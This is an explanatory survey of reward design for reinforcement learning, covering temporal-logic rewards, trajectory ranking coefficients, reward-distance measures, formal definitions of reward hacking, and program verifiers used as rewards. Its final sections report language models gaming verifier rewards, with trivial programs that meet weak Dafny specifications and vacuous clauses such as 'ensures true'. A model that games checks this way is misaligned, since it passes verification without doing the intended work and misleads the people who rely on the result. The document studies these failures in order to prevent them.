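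A discounted reward is much less sensitive. If each step without a breakdown earns 1 and γ is 0.99, the perfect setting returns 100 and the other returns 99.99. Mixing them up loses only 0.01, but such a small difference also means the reward expresses "never" poorly. The long-run averages, by contrast, are 1 and 0, and they switch places just as the formula's probabilities do. Le and colleagues' guarantee about nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this switch, since it compares policies within one environment, not across two slightly different ones.

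This matters for any check that uses a model of the environment. A modeller who rounds a probability of one in a million down to zero may reach the opposite conclusion about which policy is best. For each zero probability in the model, a reviewer should ask whether the event is physically impossible or just hasn't been observed yet.

Another approach is to calculate with ranges instead of single probabilities. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) computes the exact probability of satisfying such requirements when an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. If each setting's failure rate could be anything from zero to one in a million, the worst-case probability of satisfying the requirement is 0 for both. This doesn't help the designer choose between them, but it shows that neither can guarantee the requirement.

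### Putting the discount into the requirement

If discounted reward can't express the requirement, one can change the requirement. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use a version of temporal logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. It has its own discount factor, λ:

- "Eventually goal" is worth λⁿ if the agent first reaches the goal at step n, and 0 if it never does.
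- "Always safe" is worth 1 − λⁿ if safety first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails.
- "A and B" is worth the lower of the two values.

If every operator in a formula has the same discount factor λ, there is a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value. The reward is then faithful to the new requirement, and a learner can find a nearly optimal policy without knowing the transition probabilities. If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

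With λ = 0.99, the short route in the first example is worth 0.859 and the long one 0.740, so the short route is better under the new requirement. Favoring it is no longer a fault in the reward, but someone has to decide whether the requirement matches what people want. They could ask how large a risk of never arriving people would accept to save 20 steps. Few people would guess from the formula that λ = 0.99 means accepting a risk of up to about 18%.

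"Always" needs even more care, because the new requirement can rank a certain crash later above a small risk of crashing at once. At ten steps per second, a robot that is certain to crash after 50 seconds (step 500) scores 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. A robot that crashes at the very start in 1% of runs and never crashes in the others scores 0.990.

Discounting can also hide contradictions. No trajectory satisfies "always p, and eventually not p", and a consistency check on the undiscounted formula would detect this. If p holds for the first k steps and then fails, the discounted version scores the lower of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. At λ = 0.99, an agent that can choose when to make p false gets its highest score, about 0.5, by waiting 69 steps. A designer who wrote this requirement by mistake would see a policy with a reasonable score, so it's worth running the consistency check before adding the discount.

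### The same side in both corridors

A designer who knows the environment can, in principle, easily write a faithful reward by picking one acceptable policy and giving 0 for each action it takes and −1 for any other. But this also penalises every other acceptable policy, and there isn't always a faithful reward that treats them all equally.

Suppose a warehouse robot passes through two corridors and must keep to the same side in both. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, but left-right and right-left are not. A reward on states and actions gives one number for each side of each corridor, and a policy's return is the sum of the two numbers for the sides it takes. Each pair of policies, acceptable or unacceptable, uses all four numbers once, so the two pairs have the same total return. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both of the others. Abel and colleagues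 give a more abstract version of this example, and another in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever it is.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a set of policies is the full set of best policies for some reward if and only if one can define it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. The corridor rule fails this test because whether left is permitted in the second corridor depends on the choice in the first. A reward machine that records the first choice could enforce the rule.

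Abel and colleagues also provide a procedure that decides the question for any known, finite environment:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is these visit counts multiplied by the rewards, which are still unknown.
2. List the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and do the same for them.
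3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same return, and every policy from step 2 to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. If not, no reward can.

Checking single changes is enough because a policy that isn't best can always be improved by changing its action in one state. The procedure is fast relative to the size of its input, but the designer has to list the acceptable policies, and a grid with 25 cells and four actions has about 10¹⁵ policies.

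Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no reward that could express them, and this was more common when the policies in a set differed more from each other. The procedure can also search for one reward that works in all of several environments. Such a reward may not exist even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own, so a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face should test the plausible ones together.

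### When no penalty is large enough

Rewards fail to represent some preferences for a different reason. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues on when a reward can represent a preference between policies. The preference has to satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about time. Continuity, one of the four, means that an indifference point always exists, which the break-even calculation for driving rewards assumes.

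The requirement "Accept no extra risk of killing someone, whatever the benefit" violates continuity. In the 10 km trip, the penalty needed to require N kilometres per crash was 2N − 5, so no finite penalty can express "never". Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that such a preference needs two numbers. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties.

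If it followed its definition literally, this agent would accept a detour of any length to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Estimates of risk in traffic are nowhere near that accurate, and two estimates would almost never be exactly equal. Small errors in the estimates would therefore decide nearly every choice, and the ordinary reward would hardly ever matter.

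## Scoring a language model's reward functions without training on them

The requirement "Keep critical cases low, but don't restrict people more than necessary" is hard to express in temporal logic because no trajectory simply satisfies or breaks it. A reward function for it has to specify how much lockdown one fewer critical patient is worth. Designers often leave this to a language model, which writes the reward function as a short program, and then test the program by training a policy on it. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) scored the programs directly, without training. They also tested whether a model does better when it answers questions about trade-offs than when it writes the whole reward function at once.

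They used three simulators:

- Pandemic: raise, lower or keep the level of lockdown, from 0 to 4, at each of 192 steps.
- Insulin: choose a dose for a patient with diabetes every five minutes for 20 days.
- Traffic: control a group of self-driving cars on a highway for 300 steps.

Each task has two "true" rewards, taken from earlier work on reward hacking, which stand in for what the designer wants. In the insulin task, one prioritizes the patient's health and the other the cost of treatment. Google's Gemini 3 wrote rewards from three kinds of instruction. The first gave only the task and the available measurements, with no description of the goal. The second added a realistic description, like one a careful person might write. The third added a detailed description by a model that had seen the true reward's code, including trade-offs such as how many critical cases equal one level of lockdown.

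A language model also wrote the realistic descriptions from a summary of the true reward. In practice, the description comes first and no true reward exists, so a person's description may well match what they want less closely than these descriptions matched the true reward.

### Counting pairs in the right order

The score is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which comes from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It turns the hand-picked comparisons of the driving checks into a number. Rank pairs of trajectories once by the requirement and once by their returns. Let P be the number of pairs in the same order both times, and Q the number in opposite orders. Let X be the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only under the requirement. The coefficient is

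(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The coefficient is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Without ties, a coefficient of c means that a share (1 + c)/2 of the pairs is in the right order, so 0.85 means 92.5% and 0.27 means 63.5%.

In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, returns 4 on average. The reward ranks the gamble above the parked car, while most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs of options are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Any crash penalty above 90 would correct the last pair and bring the coefficient to 1, because the coefficient depends only on the order of the options.

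Ties lower the coefficient too. If the reward is 1 for a safe trip and 0 for everything else, the parked car ties with the crash and the gamble still ranks above both. The reward ranks four pairs correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties one, so the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55.

Potential shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state. If they start from different states, shaping shifts their returns by different amounts and may swap their order.

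### Writing the formula or answering questions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their alternative Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification, or EARS. It builds a reward in five steps:

1. Two copies of the language model hold a scripted conversation, one as the stakeholder and one as a facilitator. They list objectives, drop any that the simulator can't measure, and write a Python function for each of the others. They also guess the lowest and highest total that each function could reach over a whole run.
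2. A program invents trajectories by drawing random totals from those ranges. An imagined trajectory is only a list of totals, and it may be physically impossible.
3. From many candidate pairs, the program picks the one on which the remaining possible weights disagree most. The two trajectories differ in at most two totals, to keep the comparison simple.
4. A labeller chooses the better trajectory. This can be a person, but here it was Gemini 3 with the description in its prompt, deciding by majority over three attempts.
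5. The program fits weights that agree with the answers so far and goes back to step 2.

Suppose one imagined pandemic has an average of 1% of people critically ill and 40 steps of strict lockdown, and another has 0.5% and 120 steps. If the labeller prefers the second, avoiding half a percentage point of critical illness is worth more than 80 extra steps of lockdown to them. If a later answer shows that it is worth less than 160 steps, the exchange rate is between 80 and 160 steps per half point. Shi and Knox narrow the weights in a similar way with their "would you rather" questions, but they calculate the most informative pair instead of picking it from random draws.

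The table gives the coefficient for each true reward, averaged over three complete runs of each method, with the standard error. "Direct" means the model wrote the whole reward from the description.

| True reward | Realistic description, direct | Realistic description, EARS | Detailed description, direct | Detailed description, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic 1 | −0.37 ± 0.10 | −0.43 ± 0.16 (sign uncertain) | −0.14 ± 0.14 | 0.32 ± 0.08 |
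| Pandemic 2 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.19 | 0.71 ± 0.07 |
| Insulin 1 (health) | 0.27 ± 0.29 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.84 ± 0.00 |
| Insulin 2 (cost) | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Traffic 1 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | −0.03 ± 0.14 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.20 |
| Traffic 2 | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.03 |

On the first insulin reward, the same model with the same realistic description scored 0.27 when it wrote the formula and 0.85 when it answered questions. The description evidently contained enough information for a good reward, but the model used it poorly when it had to choose all the numbers at once. Many people in Booth and colleagues' experiment had similar trouble.

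Three runs are very few, though. A standard error of 0.29 over three runs means individual scores typically differed from their average by about 0.5, so some of the directly written insulin rewards may have been good. Only three of EARS's leads are large compared with the spread: the two on the first insulin reward, and the one on the first pandemic reward with the detailed description.

Direct prompting did better than EARS on the first traffic reward with the realistic description, and slightly better on the second with the detailed one. It may also have done slightly better on the first pandemic reward with the realistic description, but the minus sign on EARS's −0.43 there is uncertain because the paper's text lists only the first traffic reward as an exception. EARS also needs far more queries than direct prompting, since 1,000 comparisons at three attempts each take 3,000 queries.

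A longer description didn't reliably help direct prompting. On the first insulin reward, it scored 0.16 with no description, against 0.27 and 0.21 with the two descriptions. On the first pandemic reward, it scored −0.08 without a description and lower with either one. But on the second insulin reward, the score rose from −0.20 with no description to 0.79 with the realistic one, probably because few readers would guess from the task alone that the designer wanted to save money.

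### One premature lockdown for a hundred strict ones

The true rewards' formulas help explain these results. Both pandemic rewards penalize critical cases, the level of lockdown and changes to that level. The first also penalizes tightening the lockdown while the infected, critical and dead make up less than 0.5% of the population. Direct prompting from the realistic descriptions scored −0.37 on the reward with this extra penalty and 0.68 on the one without it.

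The extra term is very large. With almost no infections, the penalty is 10 for a single tightening and 0.1 for a step at the strictest level, so one premature tightening is as bad as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown, which is more than half the run. In the realistic description, the agent should be "very hesitant" about this, which hardly suggests a factor of 100. The detailed description gives the relative size of the penalties correctly but leaves out the 0.5% threshold, so the model still had to guess when the penalty applies.

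The difficulty in the first insulin reward is the shape of the penalty. The penalty is lowest at a blood sugar of about 139 mg/dL and rises to about 25 at 70 mg/dL and about 18 at 250. The formula therefore penalises a reading 69 below the ideal more than one 111 above it. A program that penalised the plain distance from 139 would rank the two readings the other way round. Both descriptions mention a target range, but neither includes numbers for it.

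Questions about imagined trajectories can correct a weight but not the shape of a function that the model wrote in the first step, so EARS's results depend heavily on that step. When the researchers replaced the model's functions with the simulator's raw measurements, in a test with labels from the true reward, the coefficient fell from 0.73 to −0.42 on the first pandemic reward and from 0.74 to 0.44 on the first insulin reward.

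Direct prompting did best on the second traffic reward, which is just the average speed of all the cars. That reward has no weights to find, and one sentence can describe it completely.

Neither method did well on the first traffic reward, which may be partly because of the true reward itself. It gives 0 for a collision, but tailgating and jerky driving can push the reward below 0. A step that earns 0.3 for speed and loses 0.5 for harsh acceleration totals −0.2, which is worse than crashing. The realistic description calls safety "the absolute baseline", so a reward function that followed it would rank crashes last and score lower as a result. A low coefficient means that the two rankings disagree, and here the language model's ranking could be the more sensible one.

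Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran EARS with labels from the true rewards, to imitate a person who knows what they want. With 2,000 noisy labels, it scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin rewards and 0.90 on the second traffic reward. Direct prompting with either description beat it on the last two. The true rewards work on real steps and can't rank imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute labeller to the true ranking of the same trajectories they used for scoring. This probably inflated EARS's scores. The scores in the table don't have this problem, because those labels came from the descriptions.

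Nobody has yet tested EARS with human labellers. The paper leaves open whether people can sensibly compare trajectories that could never happen, such as an epidemic that disappears without any restrictions.

### Practitioners with and without the coefficient

People have used the coefficient to choose and adjust rewards. Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for a version of the food-and-water grid from Booth and colleagues' experiment, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and asked them to choose the reward in each pair that better matched the ranking.

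| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The rewards, coefficients and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, more than half of the participants did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. However, the setting favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking and the correct answers both came from the number of steps an agent spends without hunger. The study shows that people benefit from a coefficient based on a correct ranking, but not that a real expert's ranking would be correct. It also didn't count the time needed to rank the trajectories.

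*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs with the researcher's preferred clip marked. All the participants could see both clips' returns under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The group with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload but changed the weights almost as often, an average of 44 times compared with 50 in the other group.

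These groups were tiny. The standard error for the five people without the coefficient was also 0.20. Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, this implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have roughly doubled.

The same paper introduces Soft-TAC, a smooth approximation of the coefficient that lets a program adjust a reward function to raise the coefficient, so people don't have to do the 44 rounds of tuning. But a high coefficient on the trajectories used for fitting is no longer an independent check, so the designer needs new trajectories to test the reward function.

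### The patient who dies on the first day

Suppose a model writes an insulin reward that subtracts a penalty for each unhealthy blood sugar reading but doesn't penalise death. Four patients survive the 20 days with returns of −10,000, −15,000, −20,000 and −30,000, and a doctor ranks their treatment in the same order. The two rankings agree on all six pairs of patients, so the coefficient is 1.

A fifth patient dies after one day. At an average penalty of 25 over 288 readings, the return is −7,200, the highest of the five, because the penalties stop when the patient dies. The doctor ranks this run last. All four new pairs are in the wrong order, and the coefficient falls to

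(6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

An optimiser that can produce any of the five runs will choose the fifth. (The true insulin rewards subtract 10¹³ for a death, which is far more than any patient's other penalties could add up to.)

The coefficient drops this sharply only because the set is so small. With n ordinary trajectories in the right order and one that the reward ranks first and the requirement last, it is (n − 3)/(n + 1):

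| Ordinary trajectories | Coefficient with the fatal run included |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.992 |

With 500 ordinary runs, the faulty reward would score higher than all but one of the averages in the earlier table, even with the fatal run in the set. The coefficient counts every pair equally, but only the top of the ranking matters for optimisation. A designer should therefore always look at the trajectories with the highest returns, which takes no extra work once the returns are known.

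That works only if the set contains such a trajectory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each reward on 500 trajectories collected at various stages of training a policy on the true reward. The early ones show an untrained policy's mistakes, and the later ones show behaviour that the true reward favours. None came from a policy trained to exploit the written reward, so they would reveal a loophole only by luck. A designer couldn't collect trajectories like these anyway, because they have no true reward to train a policy on.

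The researchers chose the coefficient over training because finding the best policy in these simulators is impractical. They also argue that, on a large and diverse enough set, the coefficient tests how a reward ranks all trajectories, not just the best ones. These are reasonable grounds for using it to compare two methods in a paper, where the true reward is known and both methods are scored on the same set, but much weaker grounds for using it to approve a single reward for use.

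Getting a diverse set is harder. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories with clearly different kinds of behaviour, and generated theirs with agents partly trained on several different rewards. Human demonstrations are another source. Muslimani and colleagues also found that coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200, which suggests that a small set can represent a larger one of the same kind, but doesn't show that either contains the behaviour an optimiser would find. For the insulin task, a designer could add scripted runs, such as one with no insulin and one with the maximum dose at every step. The second might well produce the early death.

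A similar problem arises when a program learns a reward from data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) warns that the agent trained alongside a learned reward may behave well, while an agent trained from scratch on the finished reward does not. The first agent's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the reward is good.

### Distances between whole reward functions

Instead of scoring chosen trajectories, one can compare two reward functions across the whole environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC for this, which requires no training. It first puts each reward into a standard form by adding and subtracting its averages over randomly drawn states and actions, which cancels any potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms, and the distance is

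√((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 when the standard forms are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't affect the correlation, so EPIC ignores scale as well as shaping. The paper proves that when one of the two rewards is the true one, the distance limits how much true return is lost by following the best policy for the other.

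EPIC doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities, but its comparison includes steps that can't happen, such as a pandemic that goes from no cases to millions in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be badly wrong on such inputs because they are unlike its training data. A program written by a language model may also return strange values for impossible steps, and these values change the EPIC distance even though no policy could ever collect them.

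Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that use the transition probabilities. To compute one, choose any fixed policy and let V(s) be its value from state s under the reward R. Then:

1. Replace the reward for each state and action by the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′.
2. Divide the result by its overall size.
3. Measure the difference between the two rewards treated in this way.

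The first step removes potential shaping and any shifting of reward among an action's possible next states, and the second removes differences in scale. Skalse and Abate proved that these three changes don't affect how a reward ranks policies, so the distance is 0 only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The guarantee covers every pair of policies. Suppose a designer moves from one policy to another that is at least as good under the written reward. The true return can then fall by at most

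U × distance × (highest true return − lowest true return),

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: if the distance is large, some such move causes a large loss. They show that EPIC gives neither bound when loss is measured like this.

A small example shows what the distance adds. Suppose that each day a delivery robot makes its delivery, stays in the depot or has an accident, with true rewards of 10, 0 and −50, and that a policy can give these outcomes any probabilities. Because there is only one state, the first step of the calculation subtracts the average of the three rewards from each of them. The distance ranges from 0 to 2.

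| Written reward (delivery, depot, accident) | Coefficient on the three outcomes | STARC distance | Largest possible loss, as a share of the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, −100 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 0, −45 | 1 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 10, 0, −5 | 1 | 0.55 | 50% |

All three written rewards rank the outcomes correctly, so the coefficient can't distinguish them. The last one scores a day in the depot no higher than a gamble with a one-third chance of a delivery and a two-thirds chance of an accident. The true average for that gamble is −30, which is below zero by half the range from −50 to 10.

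EPIC and STARC both compare a reward with a second reward, but a designer who already had the true reward would simply use it. These distances are therefore mainly useful to researchers who test reward-learning methods on tasks where the true reward is known. The coefficient doesn't need a second reward because it uses a person's ranking as the reference.

A designer without a true reward can still run a language model three times on the same description and measure the distance between the resulting rewards to see whether they agree. The wide spread on the first insulin reward implies that those runs produced quite different rewards, which should have been a warning. As with repeated translations into logic, agreement would be weaker evidence that the rewards are correct than disagreement is that something is wrong.

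### A higher score and a worse policy

The robot's third reward also illustrates a formal definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies such that one reward ranks the first strictly higher and the other reward ranks the second strictly higher. Under the written reward, staying in the depot every day averages 0, while making deliveries on 60% of days and having accidents on the other 40% averages 4. The true average of the policy with accidents is −14.

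A theorem shows that unhackable pairs of reward functions are extremely rare. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state can be reached. If policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

As in Abel and colleagues' procedure, a policy's return is its discounted visit counts multiplied by the rewards and summed. Each reward function's return therefore rises fastest in one direction in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. Because policies can mix actions in any proportion, some policy always allows such a change. This is true even among policies that are nearly optimal under the written reward.

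With a finite set of policies, the result changes. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A written reward that omits the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To score higher, a policy has to clean at least one more of the other two rooms, which makes up for the kitchen if it skips it. If the reward also omits the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is truly worth more.

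Now suppose the robot can clean a room with some probability. Under the reward that forgets only the kitchen, always cleaning only the attic scores 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5. The true values are 1 and 1.5, so this reward and the true reward are a hackable pair after all. For any finite set of policies, some unhackable pairs exist besides the trivial and identical ones, but a learner that adjusts probabilities gradually isn't confined to a finite set.

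Being hackable is a much weaker fault than it sounds. The robot's second reward, with −45 for an accident, is also hackable, but the largest possible loss is 1.5% of the range. Even the third reward is faithful, because its best policy, delivering every day, is also truly best. That reward becomes dangerous if the learner stops early or if the robot can't make deliveries without frequent accidents. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative because a reward counts as hackable if an increase in the written reward could make things worse. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained policies on deliberately imperfect rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

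*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive to be useful and proposes one based on a reference policy, such as the way people do the task now. The written reward must first correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the written reward is then hackable if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition ignores small losses that leave the designer no worse off than under the reference policy.

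The insulin reward that omits death could easily meet the first condition. If the reference policy is a competent doctor whose patients all survive, the written and true rewards may correlate almost perfectly on those patients' readings. Testing the second condition would expose the fault, but this requires the best policy under the written reward, which a designer can get only by solving the environment or training on the reward.

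## Program verifiers used as rewards for language models

When a language model writes computer programs, a proof can replace a person's ranking. A program verifier is software that tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. It needs no human labels, and a program that passes is certain to meet the specification, so researchers have begun to use verifiers as rewards.

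Many projects that use program verifiers as rewards for language models use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification consists mainly of `requires` clauses, which limit the inputs, and `ensures` clauses, which state what must be true of the output. For example, a method that returns the largest number in a list might have the `ensures` clause "the result is at least as large as every element".

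### A tenth of a point for compiling

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 618 programming problems. Each task file contained a description in English, a Dafny specification and an empty method for the model to fill in. The reward had three levels:

- 1.0 if the program compiles and the verifier proves it correct.
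- 0.1 if the program compiles but the verifier can't prove it.
- 0 for anything else, including attempts that change a `requires` or `ensures` clause or use a command such as `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything.

On 265 other problems, the model's average reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of the run. Programs that only compile also add to the average, so it can exceed the share of programs that the verifier proved. At the peak, that share was between 53% and 58%. The starting average of 0.022 could mean that 22% of the programs compiled and none were proved.

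The improvement looked impressive until Tan read the model's answers to five test problems, which the training software had saved at each checkpoint. Many of the verified answers were only about a line long.

In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the only `ensures` clause was `result >= 0`, which the model's program satisfied by setting the result to 0 and doing nothing else. In another problem, about the area left on a farm, the specification required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The same file defined that function as a × b − a − b + 1, so the model's program called it. The model also increasingly used standard templates that compiled but proved nothing, which earned a reward of 0.1 each time.

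| Fault | Visible before training? | A test that would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is too weak | Yes, in the task file | Submit a program that returns 0 |
| The specification names a function that computes the answer | Yes, in the task file | List the functions that `ensures` clauses mention and that a program can call |
| Programs earn credit for compiling | Yes, but in the reward code, not the task file | Submit a program that compiles and does nothing useful |

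The check against tampering caught none of this, because the model hadn't tampered with anything. Returning 0 for the cowbells also meets Tan's stricter standard of success, which requires that the specification be unchanged and that the program use no forbidden commands.

The farm program returns the right area, so its fault is of a different kind from the cowbell program's. Tan wanted the model to learn to write algorithms, and calling a finished function teaches it very little. Dafny lets a designer mark a function as "ghost", so that specifications can mention it but running code can't call it. This hardly helps when the function is a one-line formula, because the model can copy the line.

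### Why a tenth of a point matters

Whether a reward as small as 0.1 can steer a model away from a reward of 1 depends on the training method. Tan used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, in this case eight. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely.

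Suppose seven attempts score 0 and one scores 0.1 for compiling. GRPO gives the one that compiled an advantage of +2.65. A full proof with a reward of 1 would also have got +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. On a task where the model never finds a proof, GRPO therefore encourages compiling as strongly as it would encourage a proof.

The effect reverses once one attempt succeeds. With scores of 1, 0.1 and six zeros, the average is 0.1375, so the attempt that only compiled is below average and becomes less likely. The partial credit doesn't change the best policy wherever a proof is possible, but like the pit reward of +5, it changes how worse outcomes rank. A designer can do this arithmetic before training but can't predict how many tasks the model will fail to prove.

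Tan responded by filtering the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 to score each one from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how well its specification matched the English description, and for how much of the answer it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the wider collection, which comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). That paper shows some weak specifications. One, for the convolution of two lists of numbers, constrains only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of the right length would satisfy it.

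On the filtered tasks, the same training recipe raised the average reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. Removing the easy rewards made the remaining ones more meaningful but much rarer, and GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts at a task score the same. A later run used a larger model that received the verifier's error messages and had four attempts at each task. By the end, it produced proofs for 31.1% of the test tasks, up from 5.4%. Tan changed too many things at once to tell which helped.

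### What the proof covers

A verifier is sound if it never approves a program that breaks the specification. From soundness it follows that

verified program → the program meets the specification in the file.

A faithful reward needs a second step,

the program meets the specification in the file → the program does what the English description requires,

and the verifier never examines that step. On the cowbell task, every policy that returns a number of 0 or more is a best policy, so the reward isn't faithful, and a more reliable verifier wouldn't make it so.

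*DafnyCert* (2026) gives a simple test for a weak specification, which is to find two programs that both verify but return different outputs for the same valid input. For the cowbells, "return 0" and "return 1" are such a pair. The test needs some judgement, because a task such as "find any route" has several correct answers. The paper also cites IronSpec, an earlier tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

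More proofs don't necessarily expose a wrong specification. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a benchmark of 300 problems in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. Each problem has a specification in logic and a second version that a computer can run, and a theorem can establish that the two are equivalent. The researchers found errors in 14 specifications. They had already proved the theorem for nine of these, because the runnable version had the same error. A reviewer who compared each problem with its description found those nine and three others, but missed two that the researchers found while attempting proofs.

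Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a verifier will accept every correct program. A verifier can run out of time or fail to find a proof that exists, and Tan's reward then gives a correct program 0.1, the same as a wrong one that compiles. In the worst case, no program can satisfy the specification, so the highest possible reward is 0.1. *Vero* (2026) reports that such specifications can compile and pass human review. It lets a model that is stuck on a task submit a machine-checked proof that the task is impossible.

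### A specification that rules out nothing

So far the designer has supplied the specification and the model has written the program. Some projects instead have the model write specifications for existing code, because verifying that code requires them. The verifier then provides an even weaker check. Every program satisfies `ensures true`, so a model can pass the verifier with a clause that rules out nothing, much like a vacuous formula in temporal logic. *Spec-Harness* (2026) found that 25.7% of 14,934 specifications that various methods had produced and a verifier had accepted were empty in this way.

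An empty specification is harmful in a large program. When one method calls another, Dafny checks the caller using only the other method's specification, not its code. If that specification is `ensures true`, Dafny has no information about the result to use in checking the caller.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, added a test of whether a specification excludes wrong outputs. They run the program on a few inputs, record its outputs and have a language model propose wrong outputs to put in their place. For a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list, four of these tests are:

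| Input | Real output | Wrong output | "At least every element, for non-empty lists" | Same, plus "the result is in the list" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Both specifications pass verification, but the first rejects one of the four wrong outputs and the second rejects three. Adding a clause for empty lists would catch the last one. The researchers build about 12 tests per program before training.

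One version of the paper gives the reward as 0.05 for an answer in the right format, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs rejected. The last part counts only if the specification verifies. An empty specification would still earn 0.50 for the first three parts, so the reward needs two safeguards. The first gives a score of 0 to any answer that contains an `assume` statement or alters the program. The second does the same for trivial clauses such as `ensures true`, `ensures x == x` or `requires false`, which excludes every input. Huang and colleagues report that without the second safeguard, the model quickly collapsed into writing such clauses.

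A list of forbidden clauses can't cover every useless one. "The result is at least −1" is true of the method above and isn't on the list. It rejects none of the four wrong outputs, yet it would earn 0.50 if it verified. A full specification earns 1.0 if the verifier proves it and 0.20 if not. If the weak one is sure to verify, the full one has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being proved is above

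(0.50 − 0.20) / (1.0 − 0.20) = 37.5%.

This break-even point is of the same kind as the one for a car that can either drive or stay parked. A designer can calculate it from the four numbers and compare it with how often the untrained model proves a full specification.

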